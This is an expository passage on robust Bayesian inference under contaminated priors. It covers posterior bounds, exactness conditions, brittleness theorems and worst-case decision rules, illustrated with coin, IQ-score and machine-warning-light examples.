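An event's probability is the expectation of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a general payoff u(θ), the best and worst contaminants still each put all their mass on a single hypothesis. This is because a mixture of two contaminants leads to a posterior that is a weighted average of the posteriors from each one alone, so its expectation lies between theirs. With a short list of hypotheses, the agent can put the free mass on each in turn and take the highest and lowest posterior expectations as the bounds.

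The choice of hypothesis changes, because the best place for the free mass must combine a high payoff with a reasonable likelihood. Lavine gives an example that can be restated as a coin problem. A coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, with prior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After the first toss comes up tails, the chance that the next toss is heads is 12.9%. Moving the prior mass on 0.8 to 0.9 lowers this chance to 12.2%, even though the move favors heads. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads is only half as likely to produce tails as one with a 0.8 chance, so the mass that moved loses half its weight in the posterior.

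To find that place, the agent can guess a value t for the upper expectation and check whether any prior in the class exceeds it. A posterior expectation is above t exactly when the sum of prior × likelihood × (payoff − t) is positive, since the denominator in Bayes' rule is positive and doesn't affect the sign. For a contaminated prior, the largest possible value of this sum is

G(t) = (1−ε) × [sum of π0(θ)L(θ)(u(θ)−t)] + ε × [largest value of L(θ)(u(θ)−t)].

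The expression is linear in q, so again it is enough to consider choices of q that put all their mass on one hypothesis. G(t) falls as t rises. If G(t) is positive, some prior in the class gives a posterior expectation above t, and if it is negative, none does. The upper expectation is the t at which G(t) is zero. Sivaganesan uses this property for probabilities in his proofs. At the upper bound, the corresponding sum is at most zero for every prior in the class, and it equals zero for the prior that reaches the bound.

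Lavine searches for the bound by bisection. He starts with two values that the bound must lie between, tests the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the bound, and repeats. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold. He compares the test of a value t to a seesaw with its pivot at t. Each hypothesis sits at its payoff and weighs as much as its posterior probability. Moving mass to a hypothesis farther from the pivot helps only if the mass doesn't lose too much weight as a result.

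In the coin example, take ε to be 10% and let the contaminant use any chance of heads from 0 to 1. Multiplying the base prior by the likelihood of tails gives a total of 0.75, and weighting that by the chance of heads gives 0.097. So

G(t) = 0.9 × (0.097 − 0.75t) + 0.1 × [largest value of (1−θ)(θ−t)].

The largest value occurs at θ = (1+t)/2 and equals (1−t)²/4. G(t) is about 0.004 at t = 0.15 and about −0.003 at t = 0.16, so the bound lies between them, and further bisection gives 0.156. The free mass is then on a coin with a 0.58 chance of heads. This coin lies between the one that best explains the tails, which never lands heads, and the one with the highest payoff, which always lands heads but was ruled out by the first toss. For the lower expectation, the smallest value replaces the largest in G(t), which puts the mass on a coin that never lands heads and gives a bound of 0.113. The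 chance of heads on the next toss is therefore between 11.3% and 15.6%.

The search also works for continuous quantities. For a score of 115 on the intelligence test, the base posterior mean is 110.4, and with ε at 10% the posterior mean ranges from about 109.5 to 112.5. An earlier paper, *Range of posterior measures for priors with arbitrary contaminations* (1988), treats the posterior mean and variance for normal and Poisson data. The variance takes an extra step because it measures spread around a mean that changes with q.

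Lavine designed his search for density-bounded classes, so it also works for the pari-mutuel class. In the insertion problem, the agent ranks the hypotheses by L(θ)(u(θ)−t) and deletes a share ε of the held probability, from the bottom of the list for the upper expectation or from the top for the lower. The agent has to sort again at each step of the search because this ranking depends on t, whereas before any data a single ranking by payoff is enough.

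### When the bounds are exact

A valid bound is exact only if some prior in the class, or a limit of such priors, attains it. Huber's formula is exact because putting all the free mass on the hypothesis in A with the highest likelihood makes the weight inside A as large as possible and the weight outside as small as possible. For other classes of priors, these two goals may conflict.

Suppose an agent knows that two coins are each fair but not how they are connected. Its class of priors contains every joint distribution in which each coin has an even chance of heads. The agent then learns that the coins landed the same way up. Across the class, the prior probability of two heads ranges from 0 to 0.5, and so does that of two tails. Dividing the largest probability of two heads by the sum of that probability and the smallest probability of two tails gives an upper bound of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0) =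 1 on the posterior probability of two heads. This bound is true but useless. Because each coin is fair, two heads and two tails have the same probability under every prior in the class, so the posterior is one half under every prior that allows the coins to match.

Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, identify the property that decides the matter. They give an upper bound on the posterior probability of an event for a general class of priors. They also show that, for classes that satisfy two technical conditions, the bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is 2-alternating. This means that for any events A and B,

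upper(A or B) + upper(A and B) ≤ upper(A) + upper(B).

The two coins violate this inequality. Let A be heads on the first coin and B be heads on the second. Each has an upper probability of 0.5, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 1.5, because "A or B" can have a probability as high as 1 if the coins always land on opposite sides, and "A and B" can have a probability as high as 0.5 if they always match.

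The contamination class satisfies the inequality. If A and B overlap, each of the four upper probabilities includes ε once, so the two sides are equal unless a cap at 1 makes the left side smaller. If they don't overlap, the right side has an extra ε. The pari-mutuel class and the total-variation ball also satisfy the inequality, so all the ranges in the warning-light table are exact.

One technical condition, weak compactness, roughly requires the class to contain the limits of its own members. The other, closure under majorization, requires it to contain every prior whose probabilities never exceed the class's upper probabilities. If an agent collects only three experts' priors, that class doesn't satisfy the second condition, because many other priors also stay within its upper probabilities. Bounds computed from those upper probabilities alone would then be valid but possibly too wide.

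The bound uses Choquet integrals, which extend averages to upper and lower probabilities. The upper integral of the likelihood over A takes the upper probability of the hypotheses in A whose likelihood exceeds a level t, and integrates it over all t from zero upwards. In the contamination class, this upper probability includes ε for every t below M(A), because some hypothesis in A then has a likelihood above t. The integral is therefore (1−ε)S(A) + εM(A), the numerator of Huber's formula. The lower probability contributes no ε outside A, which gives the rest of the formula.

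Augustin and Schollmeyer (2022) rely on a lemma that helps explain why the 2-alternating property matters. By this lemma, a single prior can reach the upper probabilities of all the events in a nested chain at once. The hypotheses in A whose likelihood exceeds t form such a chain as t falls. When t reaches zero, the agent can extend the chain by adding the hypotheses outside A, starting with those that fit the data worst. The prior that reaches every upper probability along this chain gives A the most weight and everything else the least.

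In *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem by letting the likelihood, like the prior, vary within a set. To bound the posterior probability of A from above, they use the highest likelihoods inside A and the lowest ones outside. The bound is again exact if the upper prior probability is 2-alternating, given similar technical conditions. They expect the theorem to save computation in Bayesian neural networks, where an existing method applies Bayes' rule to every combination of extreme priors and likelihoods. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) contaminates both the prior and the likelihood of a machine-learning model and uses Wasserman and Kadane's results to bound the model's predictions.

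Caprio and colleagues also prove that the upper posterior is 2-alternating whenever the upper prior is, so an agent can apply the theorem again when new data arrive. But if there are more than two hypotheses and the agent keeps only the upper and lower probabilities of events between updates, its ranges can become wider than necessary, because these probabilities allow some posteriors that no prior in the original class could have produced. An agent that stores the original prior and the likelihoods of all the data so far can avoid this by applying Huber's formula once to all the data.

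Pericchi's point that an imprecise likelihood usually matters more than an imprecise prior also applies to the machine. Suppose the agent knows only that the warning light comes on with probability 0.1 to 0.3 if the machine is safe and 0.7 to 0.9 if it is unsafe. With the contaminated prior from before, the posterior for "safe" then lies between 0.51 and 0.90, instead of between 0.70 and 0.83. If the agent fully trusted the base prior and was unsure only about the light, the range would be 0.68 to 0.89, still wider than the range from the contaminated prior alone.

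## Sample size, shape limits and brittleness

A single warning light widened the agent's range for "safe". A long run of evidence might narrow it again, but more data can make a faulty prior harmless only for some questions and some kinds of fault.

Suppose an agent is estimating a quantity θ. Its base prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ε is 10%, and the contaminant may be any distribution. The agent takes n measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0.

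### Fixed regions and shrinking intervals

Take a fixed region first, the values of θ between −0.5 and 0.5. The earlier formula for its lower posterior, p ÷ [1 + k × r(not A)], applies with k equal to one ninth. Here the best likelihood outside the region, as a multiple of the base prior's average, is

r(not A) = √(n+1) × e^(−nd²/2),

where d is the distance from the sample mean to the edge of the region.

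The exponential factor arises because each new measurement is evidence against a wrong value of θ, and the likelihood ratios multiply. The square root comes from the base prior. Only values of θ within about 1/√n of the sample mean fit n measurements well, and the base prior's probability on those values shrinks in proportion, so its average likelihood falls only as 1/√(n+1) relative to the best likelihood. With several unknown quantities it falls faster, typically as n^(−3/2) for three, but an exponential decline eventually overtakes any power of n. After 100 measurements, r(not A) is about 0.00004 and the lower posterior of the region is 0.999995.

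Analysts often report a 95% credible interval, a range of values with 95% posterior probability under the base prior. This interval shrinks as data arrive.

| Measurements | Lower posterior of −0.5 to 0.5 | 95% credible interval | Lower posterior of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | ±1.39 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.999995 | ±0.195 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | almost exactly 1 | ±0.0196 | 0.36 |

The edge of the interval is always 1.96 posterior standard deviations from the sample mean, so a hypothesis just outside it has 38% of the best likelihood when n is 1 and about 15% when n is large. The exponential factor therefore levels off while √(n+1) keeps growing, and the interval's lower probability tends to 0. After 10,000 measurements, free mass placed just beyond 0.0196 can make up 62% of the posterior. *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1994)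 discusses the general problem of sets of posteriors that diverge as evidence increases.

The practical damage is smaller than 0.36 suggests, because the rival hypothesis differs from the sample mean by only 0.02. An agent that wants a lower probability of 95% can use a wider interval than the usual 1.96 posterior standard deviations on each side. It needs about 2.6 after 100 measurements, 3.3 after 10,000 and 3.9 after a million. This multiplier grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n, much more slowly than the standard deviation falls, so more data still shrink the wider intervals despite the contaminated prior, from ±0.26 to ±0.033 to ±0.0039.

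More measurements can correct for a corrupted prior only if the base prior gives some probability to values near the truth. Every prior in the contamination class keeps a fraction 1−ε of the base prior, so none can rule out a value that the base prior allows. If the base prior gives no probability to a small region around the truth, the lower posterior probability of that region stays at 0 however many measurements the agent takes.

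The insertion problem has the same weakness in a milder form, because the lower posterior of a region is 0 whenever its held prior probability is at most ε. The clean prior may have excluded such a region, in which case no amount of data would have led the clean agent there. In the example, the held prior gives only 8% to the values between −0.1 and 0.1, so the lower posterior of that region is 0 for every sample size. After about 240 measurements, the 95% credible interval is narrow enough that its lower posterior is 0 too.

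*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) uses a similar construction to show that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive to small changes in the prior as data accumulate. If the prior is continuous, another prior within total-variation distance ε of it gives zero probability to a small ball around the truth. With more data, the first prior's posterior concentrates around the truth and the second's around a different value, until the two barely overlap. Sprungk also notes that the contamination class excludes such priors. An agent can therefore rely on more data when its prior may have omitted something, but not when corruption may have removed probability from part of the prior.

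### Limits on the contaminant's shape

The usual way to narrow the range is to limit the shape of the contaminant, which rules out a spike just outside the credible interval.

Berger and Berliner considered symmetric contaminants with a single peak, and also contaminants of any shape that leave the whole prior with a single peak. In *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) derived the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for contaminants with a single peak, with or without requiring symmetry.

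Suppose the whole prior must have its only peak at 0. A contaminant that raises the density at 3 must then keep it at least as high everywhere between 0 and 3, so the most it can add is a flat shelf on the slope of the base prior, not a spike. Sivaganesan proves that, when the likelihood also has a single peak, the prior that gives an interval its highest posterior probability equals (1−ε)π0 except on one such shelf. The prior that gives the lowest has at most two shelves. Finding the highest probability therefore requires a search over one number, and finding the lowest requires a search over three.

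This limit removes the problem with large samples. If the sample mean is 0, no prior with its only peak at 0 can bring the lower probability of the 95% interval below 0.949 after 100 or more measurements, because a density that never rises away from 0 can't favor outlying values more than a flat prior does. If the sample mean is 1, the lower probability settles at about 0.93 as n grows. It stays below 0.95 because a flat section that starts at the peak can end exactly at the edge of the interval nearest 0, which leaves the prior higher just outside the interval than inside.

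Sivaganesan gives an example with one measurement, which has a standard deviation of 1. The base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, ε is 10%, and every prior in the class has its only peak at 0. For an observation of 1, which agrees well with the base prior, the 95% credible interval runs from −0.93 to 2.27, and he reports that its posterior probability ranges from 0.945 to 0.951. For an observation of 3, which agrees less well, the interval runs from 0.40 to 3.60, and the reported range is 0.861 to 0.963.

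These published ranges appear too narrow. For example, one prior equals nine tenths of the base prior everywhere except between 2.48 and 4.97, where it is constant. It has a single peak at 0, so it belongs to the class, but for the observation of 3 it gives the interval a posterior probability of only 0.79. One likely cause is that the printed formula divides the base prior's weight by ε but not the contaminant's, which understates the contaminant's influence. The ranges below come directly from the definitions.

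| Contaminants allowed, with ε at 10% | Observation of 1 | Observation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Any that leave the whole prior with its only peak at 0 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Only those symmetric about 0 with a single peak there | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

The pattern in his results still holds after the correction. If the analyst accepts the single-peak assumption, 10% contamination has little effect when the observation agrees with the prior. The range is several times as wide when they conflict, because the base prior predicted the data poorly and the contaminant therefore gets more weight in the posterior.

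Another kind of limit fixes some of the prior's probabilities. In *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996) use the same base prior and examine the probability that θ is below 0. The expert assigns 25% probability to values below −0.954, 50% to values between −0.954 and 0.954, and 25% to values above 0.954. Every contaminant must assign the same three probabilities. With ε at 20% and an observation of 0, the posterior probability that θ is below 0 can vary by 0.21.

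Moreno and colleagues argue that an expert's doubts are usually about the tails, so ε should vary from place to place. If the agent fully trusts the prior's shape in the middle but only half trusts it in the tails, the width falls from 0.21 to 0.13. ε can vary only because the expert has fixed some probabilities. They prove that if q may be any distribution, ε must be the same everywhere, since otherwise the mixture might not sum to 1.

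Their method also shows what to ask the expert next. Uncertainty about the middle of the prior alone gives the range a width of 0.17, so asking for more tail probabilities cannot make it narrower than that. If the expert also confirms that values from −0.954 to 0 have a probability of 25%, the width falls to 0.087. The best question depends on the observation, and they admit that choosing it this way lets the data influence the elicitation.

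### Letting the data choose the prior

Berger and Berliner's main proposal lets the data influence the prior much more. The analyst picks the type-II maximum likelihood prior, which is the prior in the class that gives the observed data the highest probability, and then applies Bayes' rule to it as usual instead of computing a range. The probability of the data under a contaminated prior is (1−ε)m0 + εm_q, so the analyst needs to find the allowed q with the largest m_q.

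If q may be any distribution, the best choice is a spike on the hypothesis that fits the data best. In Berger's intelligence test, with ε at 10%, a score of 115 then gives an estimate of 111.4 for the child's true score, close to the 110.4 from the base prior alone. A score of 160 gives an estimate of 159.6, compared with 141.5 from the base prior alone. This behavior is attractive because the prior influences the estimate when the data agree with it and has little effect when they don't, without the analyst having to decide in advance which case applies.

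The objection to this method is that it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, which produces too much confidence. After a score of 160, the selected prior gives a posterior with a standard deviation of 2.8 and 98% of its probability on a true score of exactly 160. But the test itself has a standard deviation of 10, so one score can't determine a child's ability more precisely than that without prior information. Here the extra precision came from a spike that the analyst put at 160 after seeing the score.

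Limiting the shape makes this less severe. If the whole prior must keep its single peak, the selected prior has a flat stretch around the data instead of a spike. In Sivaganesan's example with an observation of 3, the flat stretch runs from about 1.9 to 3.5, and the posterior keeps a sensible spread. The analyst still uses the data twice, once to select the prior and once to update it, and gets one answer with no indication of how much it would have changed under other priors in the class.

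### Why shape limits don't bind an adversary

Shape limits suit rough elicitation, where the correct prior shares the features the expert described. Someone who plants beliefs need not follow these limits, and may even have planted the peak that the analyst holds fixed.

Using the data to choose the prior fails for a different reason against the seller of the preventive treatment, who planted a 1% probability that the patient is a carrier. Suppose she chooses whichever possible clean prior best predicts her positive test. Carriers nearly always test positive, so she keeps all the probability the seller planted and removes genuine probability that she is not a carrier.

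Allowing arbitrary contamination can also overstate the harm an adversary can do, because the worst spike depends on data he usually can't see in advance. If he puts a tenth of the prior on θ = 0.5 and 100 measurements then average 0, the spike's share of the posterior is about four in a million. After 10,000 measurements, a spike has a noticeable effect only if it is within about 0.04 of the sample mean, where believing it does little harm in most decisions. A large sample therefore protects an agent well against an adversary who can only add beliefs before the data arrive, but much less well against one who can also choose the data or delete beliefs.

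### The brittleness theorems

So far, the agent has trusted the likelihood and most of its base prior. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) found that if an agent can't rely on both, its posterior bounds can be as wide as possible, however much data it has.

In their setting, each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution for the data. For example, an agent may observe numbers between 0 and 1 and want to know their long-run mean. Its prior assigns probabilities to all the distributions that could be producing the numbers. The agent sees n of these numbers, each only to within a small distance δ because real instruments have limited precision.

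One theorem is about an agent that can specify only its beliefs about the first k moments of the unknown distribution (the mean, the average square, the average cube and so on). The class contains every prior that agrees with those beliefs. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove that the lower and upper posterior expectations of the mean tend to 0 and 1 as δ shrinks. This holds for any number of moments and observations, provided that the stated beliefs spread smoothly over the possible moments. The result is surprising because the mean is the first moment, so every prior in the class starts with the same beliefs about it.

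The other theorem concerns a model that is slightly wrong. The agent starts with an ordinary model and prior but allows each hypothesis's distribution for the data to change by a small amount α, measured for instance in total-variation distance. The only important condition is that no hypothesis concentrates the data on a single point. If the agent observes the data precisely enough, the range of posterior expectations is at least as wide as the full range of values the prior allowed. The required precision depends on α but not on the number of observations. If the prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of every hypothesis, as Bayesians usually recommend, that range includes every value possible under the model.

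In both theorems, the gap between the answers from different priors or models in the class diverges, though the agent regarded all of those priors and models as acceptable before it saw the data. Neither theorem implies that any particular prior gives a bad answer.

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the cause with a model that has one parameter θ and a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. Observations tend to be near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. The agent observes one number, 0.5, and by symmetry its posterior expectation of the mean is also 0.5.

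The new model differs from the old one in a narrow notch around 0.5, where the density under every hypothesis with θ below 0.999 is divided by a billion. If the notch is narrow enough, the total-variation distance between the two models is close to zero. But the agent observed 0.5, which is now almost impossible under nearly every hypothesis. It was also unlikely under the hypotheses with θ above 0.999, but by much less than a factor of a billion, so those hypotheses now have almost all of the posterior probability. The expected mean moves from one half to almost 1. A notch that spares only the smallest values of θ would move it to almost 0.

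This works because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data. If the class allows the data to have almost zero probability under all but a few extreme hypotheses, those hypotheses get nearly all of the posterior.

How precise the data must be matters a great deal in practice. For a uniform prior on the moments and one observation, Owhadi and colleagues prove that the upper posterior expectation of the mean is at least

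1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

For this to guarantee an upper expectation of 0.9, δ has to be about one millionth when the agent specifies only the mean, about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when it specifies two moments, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when it specifies ten. The last is far finer than any instrument can measure. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so brittleness may begin at coarser precision, but it doesn't show that brittleness affects an agent with ordinary data and ten well-chosen moments.

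An obvious repair is to require every hypothesis to give the observed data a reasonable probability. Owhadi and colleagues test this in an example where the agent wants the probability that a number exceeds 0.75, and its prior expectation of the overall mean is 0.375. Each hypothesis must give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. If α is 1, all hypotheses give the data the same probability, so the agent can't learn anything and the upper bound stays at its prior value of 0.5. As δ shrinks, the upper bound tends to 0.8 for α = 2 and to 0.99 for α = 10, whatever the number of observations.

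If the factor applies to each observation separately, more data make the bound worse. Even a 10% allowance either way on each observation gives an upper bound of about 0.87 after ten observations and more than 0.9999 after fifty. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, since an agent learns only because some hypotheses predict the data better than others, and the same differences allow a small change in the prior to have a large effect.

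### Replies to the brittleness theorems

One objection is that nobody would hold a prior with a notch exactly where the data fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that in robust Bayesian analysis the worst prior always depends on the data, so rejecting these priors for that reason would mean rejecting the whole method. This is partly fair, since the worst spike in the contamination class also depends on the data. But an agent can accept bounds that depend on the data and still have good reasons to exclude notches. Owhadi and colleagues also accept that such bounds are not the only measure of robustness. One alternative is to measure how much the posterior would vary over all the data the agent might see, instead of fixing the data first.

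Owhadi and Scovel, in an update also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider this alternative and again find brittleness, this time from priors that put little or no probability near the truth. Christian Hennig objected in a comment on the update that Bayesians can avoid such priors because the priors look silly. The reply was that he is right if the set of possible parameter values is bounded and one of them is correct, since a prior that puts some probability in every neighborhood is then robust. If the set is unbounded, some neighborhood always has very little probability. Owhadi and Scovel also argue that if no parameter value is exactly correct, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior may not be robust.

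Sprungk's stability results apply more directly to contamination classes. They can be stated using a likelihood scaled to a maximum of 1, with Z as the probability of the data under the base prior on that scale. He proves that if another prior is within a total-variation distance of ε from the base prior, the two posterior probabilities of any event differ by at most 2ε/Z. Every prior in the contamination class is that close, so the result covers the whole class. For the warning light, Z is 0.23 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.29, and ε is 5%. The posterior for "safe" can therefore change by at most 0.35 under this bound, and the largest actual change is 0.13.

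The guarantee weakens as data accumulate. In the example with normal measurements, Z is 1/√(n+1). With ε at 10%, the bound on the change in any posterior probability is 0.28 after one measurement and about 2 after a hundred, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. After 10,000 measurements, ε would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to guarantee that no posterior probability changes by more than 0.1. So the result shows that small enough errors in the prior are harmless for any given data, but it doesn't show that 10% is small enough.

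Sprungk explains that this is compatible with the brittleness theorems because fixing k moments doesn't keep a prior close to any base prior, so the class of priors that share those moments is much larger than a set of small perturbations. In the contamination class, every prior gives the data a probability of at least (1−ε)m0, but the mechanism behind brittleness works only when that probability can fall almost to zero.

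The theorem about slightly wrong models and Sprungk's results use different measures of change. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models over all possible data, and a narrow notch barely affects that comparison. Sprungk compares the likelihoods of the observed data. Dividing those likelihoods by a billion changes their logarithms by about 21 for nearly every hypothesis, which is a very large change on his scale.

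An agent that trusts its likelihood and contaminates only its prior is therefore safe from this form of brittleness. Contaminating the likelihood in Huber's way, where the contaminant can only add probability, doesn't give the same protection. In the model with the observation at 0.5, suppose each hypothesis with θ above 0.999 has an extra 1% chance of producing a number in the observed window, and the other hypotheses are unchanged. If the agent measures to within one ten-millionth, those extreme hypotheses get about 99% of the posterior, because an ordinary hypothesis assigns almost no probability to such a narrow window.

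If the agent rounds the same observation to one decimal place, the extra 1% raises the share of the extreme hypotheses to only about 0.02%. David Rohde, another commenter on the update, suggested dividing the possible values into a few intervals for this reason. Owhadi and Scovel agree that coarse enough rounding restores robustness, though it makes the agent somewhat less able to converge on the truth. Very precise data help an agent only if its likelihood is accurate at the same precision, so an agent that doubts its likelihood may do better by discarding some digits.

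## Choosing an act by its worst case

The patient with the positive test could decide on treatment without settling on one probability, because treatment was worthwhile across the whole range. Often, though, one act does better under some priors in the class and another does better under others. The agent then needs a rule for choosing between them as well as a method for computing bounds.

The worst-case rule finds each act's lowest expected payoff over the class and chooses the act for which this figure is highest. Statisticians call it gamma-minimax, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. Under arbitrary contamination and before any data arrive, an act's score is the lower expectation from earlier:

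(1−ε) × (expected payoff under π0) + ε × (worst payoff).

Suppose running the machine with the warning light earns 1 unit if it is safe and loses 3 if it is unsafe, while leaving it off earns nothing. If the base probability of "safe" is 0.95, running has an expected payoff of 0.8. At ε = 5%, its score is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−3) = 0.61, so the agent runs the machine as long as the light stays dark and nothing else changes.

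An ε of 0 gives ordinary maximization of expected payoff, and an ε of 1 gives the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which ignores the base prior. For values in between, ε determines how much base expected payoff the agent will give up to raise the worst payoff. At an ε of 5%, it will give up one unit if this raises the worst payoff by more than 19 units.

### Hodges and Lehmann's cap and Ellsberg's index

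The idea of combining a guessed prior with a limit on worst-case loss dates from Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. Wald's minimax rule ignores past experience, and a Bayesian who trusts a guessed prior has no protection if the guess is bad. Hodges and Lehmann's compromise is to consider only procedures whose maximum expected loss exceeds the minimax level by no more than a chosen amount, and to pick the one with the lowest average loss under the guessed prior.

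Suppose the machine can also run at half speed, earning 0.6 if safe and losing 1.5 if unsafe. The minimax act is to leave it off, with a maximum loss of 0. If the cap allows a loss of up to 2, it rules out full speed, and half speed has the higher base expectation of the two remaining acts. The weighted score also selects half speed, but only if ε is between about 17% and 25%. The act with the highest weighted score always solves some capped problem, because any act with at least as good a worst payoff and a better base expectation would have a higher score.

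Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, turned the cap into a weighted average and used it to explain a puzzling pattern of choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people he asked preferred a $100 bet on red to one on black, but preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. These preferences violate the axioms of rational choice that L. J. Savage published in 1954. Savage was among those who kept them after reflection, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

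Ellsberg's proposal was to give each act the index

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1−ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the reasonable distributions),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. Let the prize be worth 6, let the best estimate give each color one third, and let ρ be 1/4. The bet on red then scores 2 and the bet on black 0.5, while "black or yellow" scores 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5, which matches the usual choices. If a few draws from the urn raise ρ to 3/4, the bet on black rises to 1.5 and the gap narrows.

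The contamination score is this index with ρ = 1−ε and every distribution counted as reasonable. With an arbitrary contaminant, however, the rule no longer explains Ellsberg's urn. Each of the four bets can lose, so each has a worst payoff of 0. Red and black then tie at 2(1−ε), and the two combined bets also tie with each other. The rule recovers the pattern only if the contaminant gives red a probability of one third, the known share of red balls. An arbitrary contaminant suits an agent that distrusts all of its prior equally, but using one means treating any part the agent has checked as no more reliable than the rest.

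### What the axioms require

Ellsberg showed that reasonable people can choose this way, but left open what else this commits them to. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) answered that question with six conditions on preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper they published in 1989. In their setting, an act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives an even chance of either act's result in every state.

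Four of the conditions are standard. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. If it prefers f to g and g to h, then mixing a small enough amount of h into f gives an act that is still better than g, and mixing a small enough amount of f into h gives one that is still worse than g. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. Finally, the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

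The new condition, certainty-independence, requires an agent that prefers f to g to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a constant act, meaning one whose result is the same in every state. The classical condition requires this for mixtures with any third act, which is too strong, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Mixing the bets on red and on black half-and-half with a bet on yellow gives an even chance of winning if the ball is red or yellow in the first case, and if it is black or yellow in the second. The preference for red over black then reverses, because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red. A constant act can't hedge either bet, so mixing it in gives the agent no reason to reverse its preference.

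The remaining condition, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and on black when a ball is drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of the two colors. If they toss a fair coin to pick the color, their chance of winning is 50% whatever the mix.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies these conditions exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors, and that its preferences determine the set uniquely.

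Uncertainty aversion is the easiest of the six axioms to doubt. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, cite experiments in which the people who usually avoid ambiguity sometimes seek it. These experiments count against the worst-case rule as a description of people, but they don't settle whether a careful agent should follow it. Nakamura and Yanagita also describe two bets on an urn with four colors. One pays $105 on red and $95 on green, the other pays $95 on red and $105 on green, and both pay nothing on blue or black. Mixing the bets hardly reduces the uncertainty, yet the axiom requires the agent to like the mixture at least as much as either bet. They propose a weaker axiom that requires this only when the mixture removes the uncertainty completely. Under the weaker axiom, the agent evaluates each act in two ways, each combining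 an optimistic and a pessimistic choice of prior, and uses the lower result.

Many sets of priors satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, including the pari-mutuel class. Nishimura and Ozaki's *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (2002; revised version published in 2006) gives axioms that single out the contamination class. It starts from five axioms of Schmeidler's, including the requirement that mixing two acts with a third preserve the preference between them whenever all three rank the states in the same order and so can't hedge one another. It then adds two axioms for a given ε.

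Under one axiom, no act is better than a lottery that gives the act's best result with probability 1−ε and its worst with probability ε. It follows that every act is as good as some lottery that gives the act's worst result with probability ε and a fixed prize with probability 1−ε. Under the other axiom, if one act is at least as good as another in every state, its prize must be at least as good, and the prize for a mixture of acts must be the same mixture of their prizes. These axioms are jointly equivalent to ranking acts by the contamination score, which gives weight ε to the utility of an act's worst result and weight 1−ε to the act's expected utility.

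Under this score, ε shows up in the prices an agent would pay. Before the warning light, a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is safe is worth 0.9025 to the agent, and a ticket that pays 1 if it is unsafe is worth 0.0475. Together the tickets are certain to pay 1, but their separate prices sum to 0.95. The shortfall of 0.05 is ε, and it is the same for every event that is neither certain nor impossible. In the pari-mutuel class, the shortfall shrinks for events with very low probability, so an observer who saw enough prices could tell which class an agent was using.

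The theorems do not determine which set of priors an agent ought to have. An agent that uses the contamination class when somebody has planted beliefs in its prior satisfies all of these axioms, but it may still be protecting itself against the wrong kind of error.

### The machine after the warning

The light now comes on. If p is the posterior probability that the machine is safe, running it has an expected payoff of p − 3(1−p) = 4p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.75. With ε at 5%, the earlier posterior ranges give these results.

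| | Lowest posterior for "safe" | Lowest expected payoff from running | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 0.826 | +0.30 | Run |
| Something left out | 0.698 | −0.21 | Leave off |
| Something put in | 0.818 | +0.27 | Run |
| Possibly both | 0.692 | −0.23 | Leave off |

The score of −0.21 is 0.845 × 0.30 + 0.155 × (−3), since the contaminant can make up 15.5% of the posterior. If that share were 5%, the score would be +0.14 and the agent would run the machine.

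Given the light, running breaks even when the prior for "unsafe" is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. An omission allows a prior as high as 9.75%, while an insertion allows at most 5.3%, so the two problems lead to different choices.

The agent leaves the machine off if ε is above 2.8% in the omission problem, but only if ε is above 35% in the insertion problem. For this decision, knowing whether mass could have gone missing is much more important than knowing whether ε is 4% or 6%.

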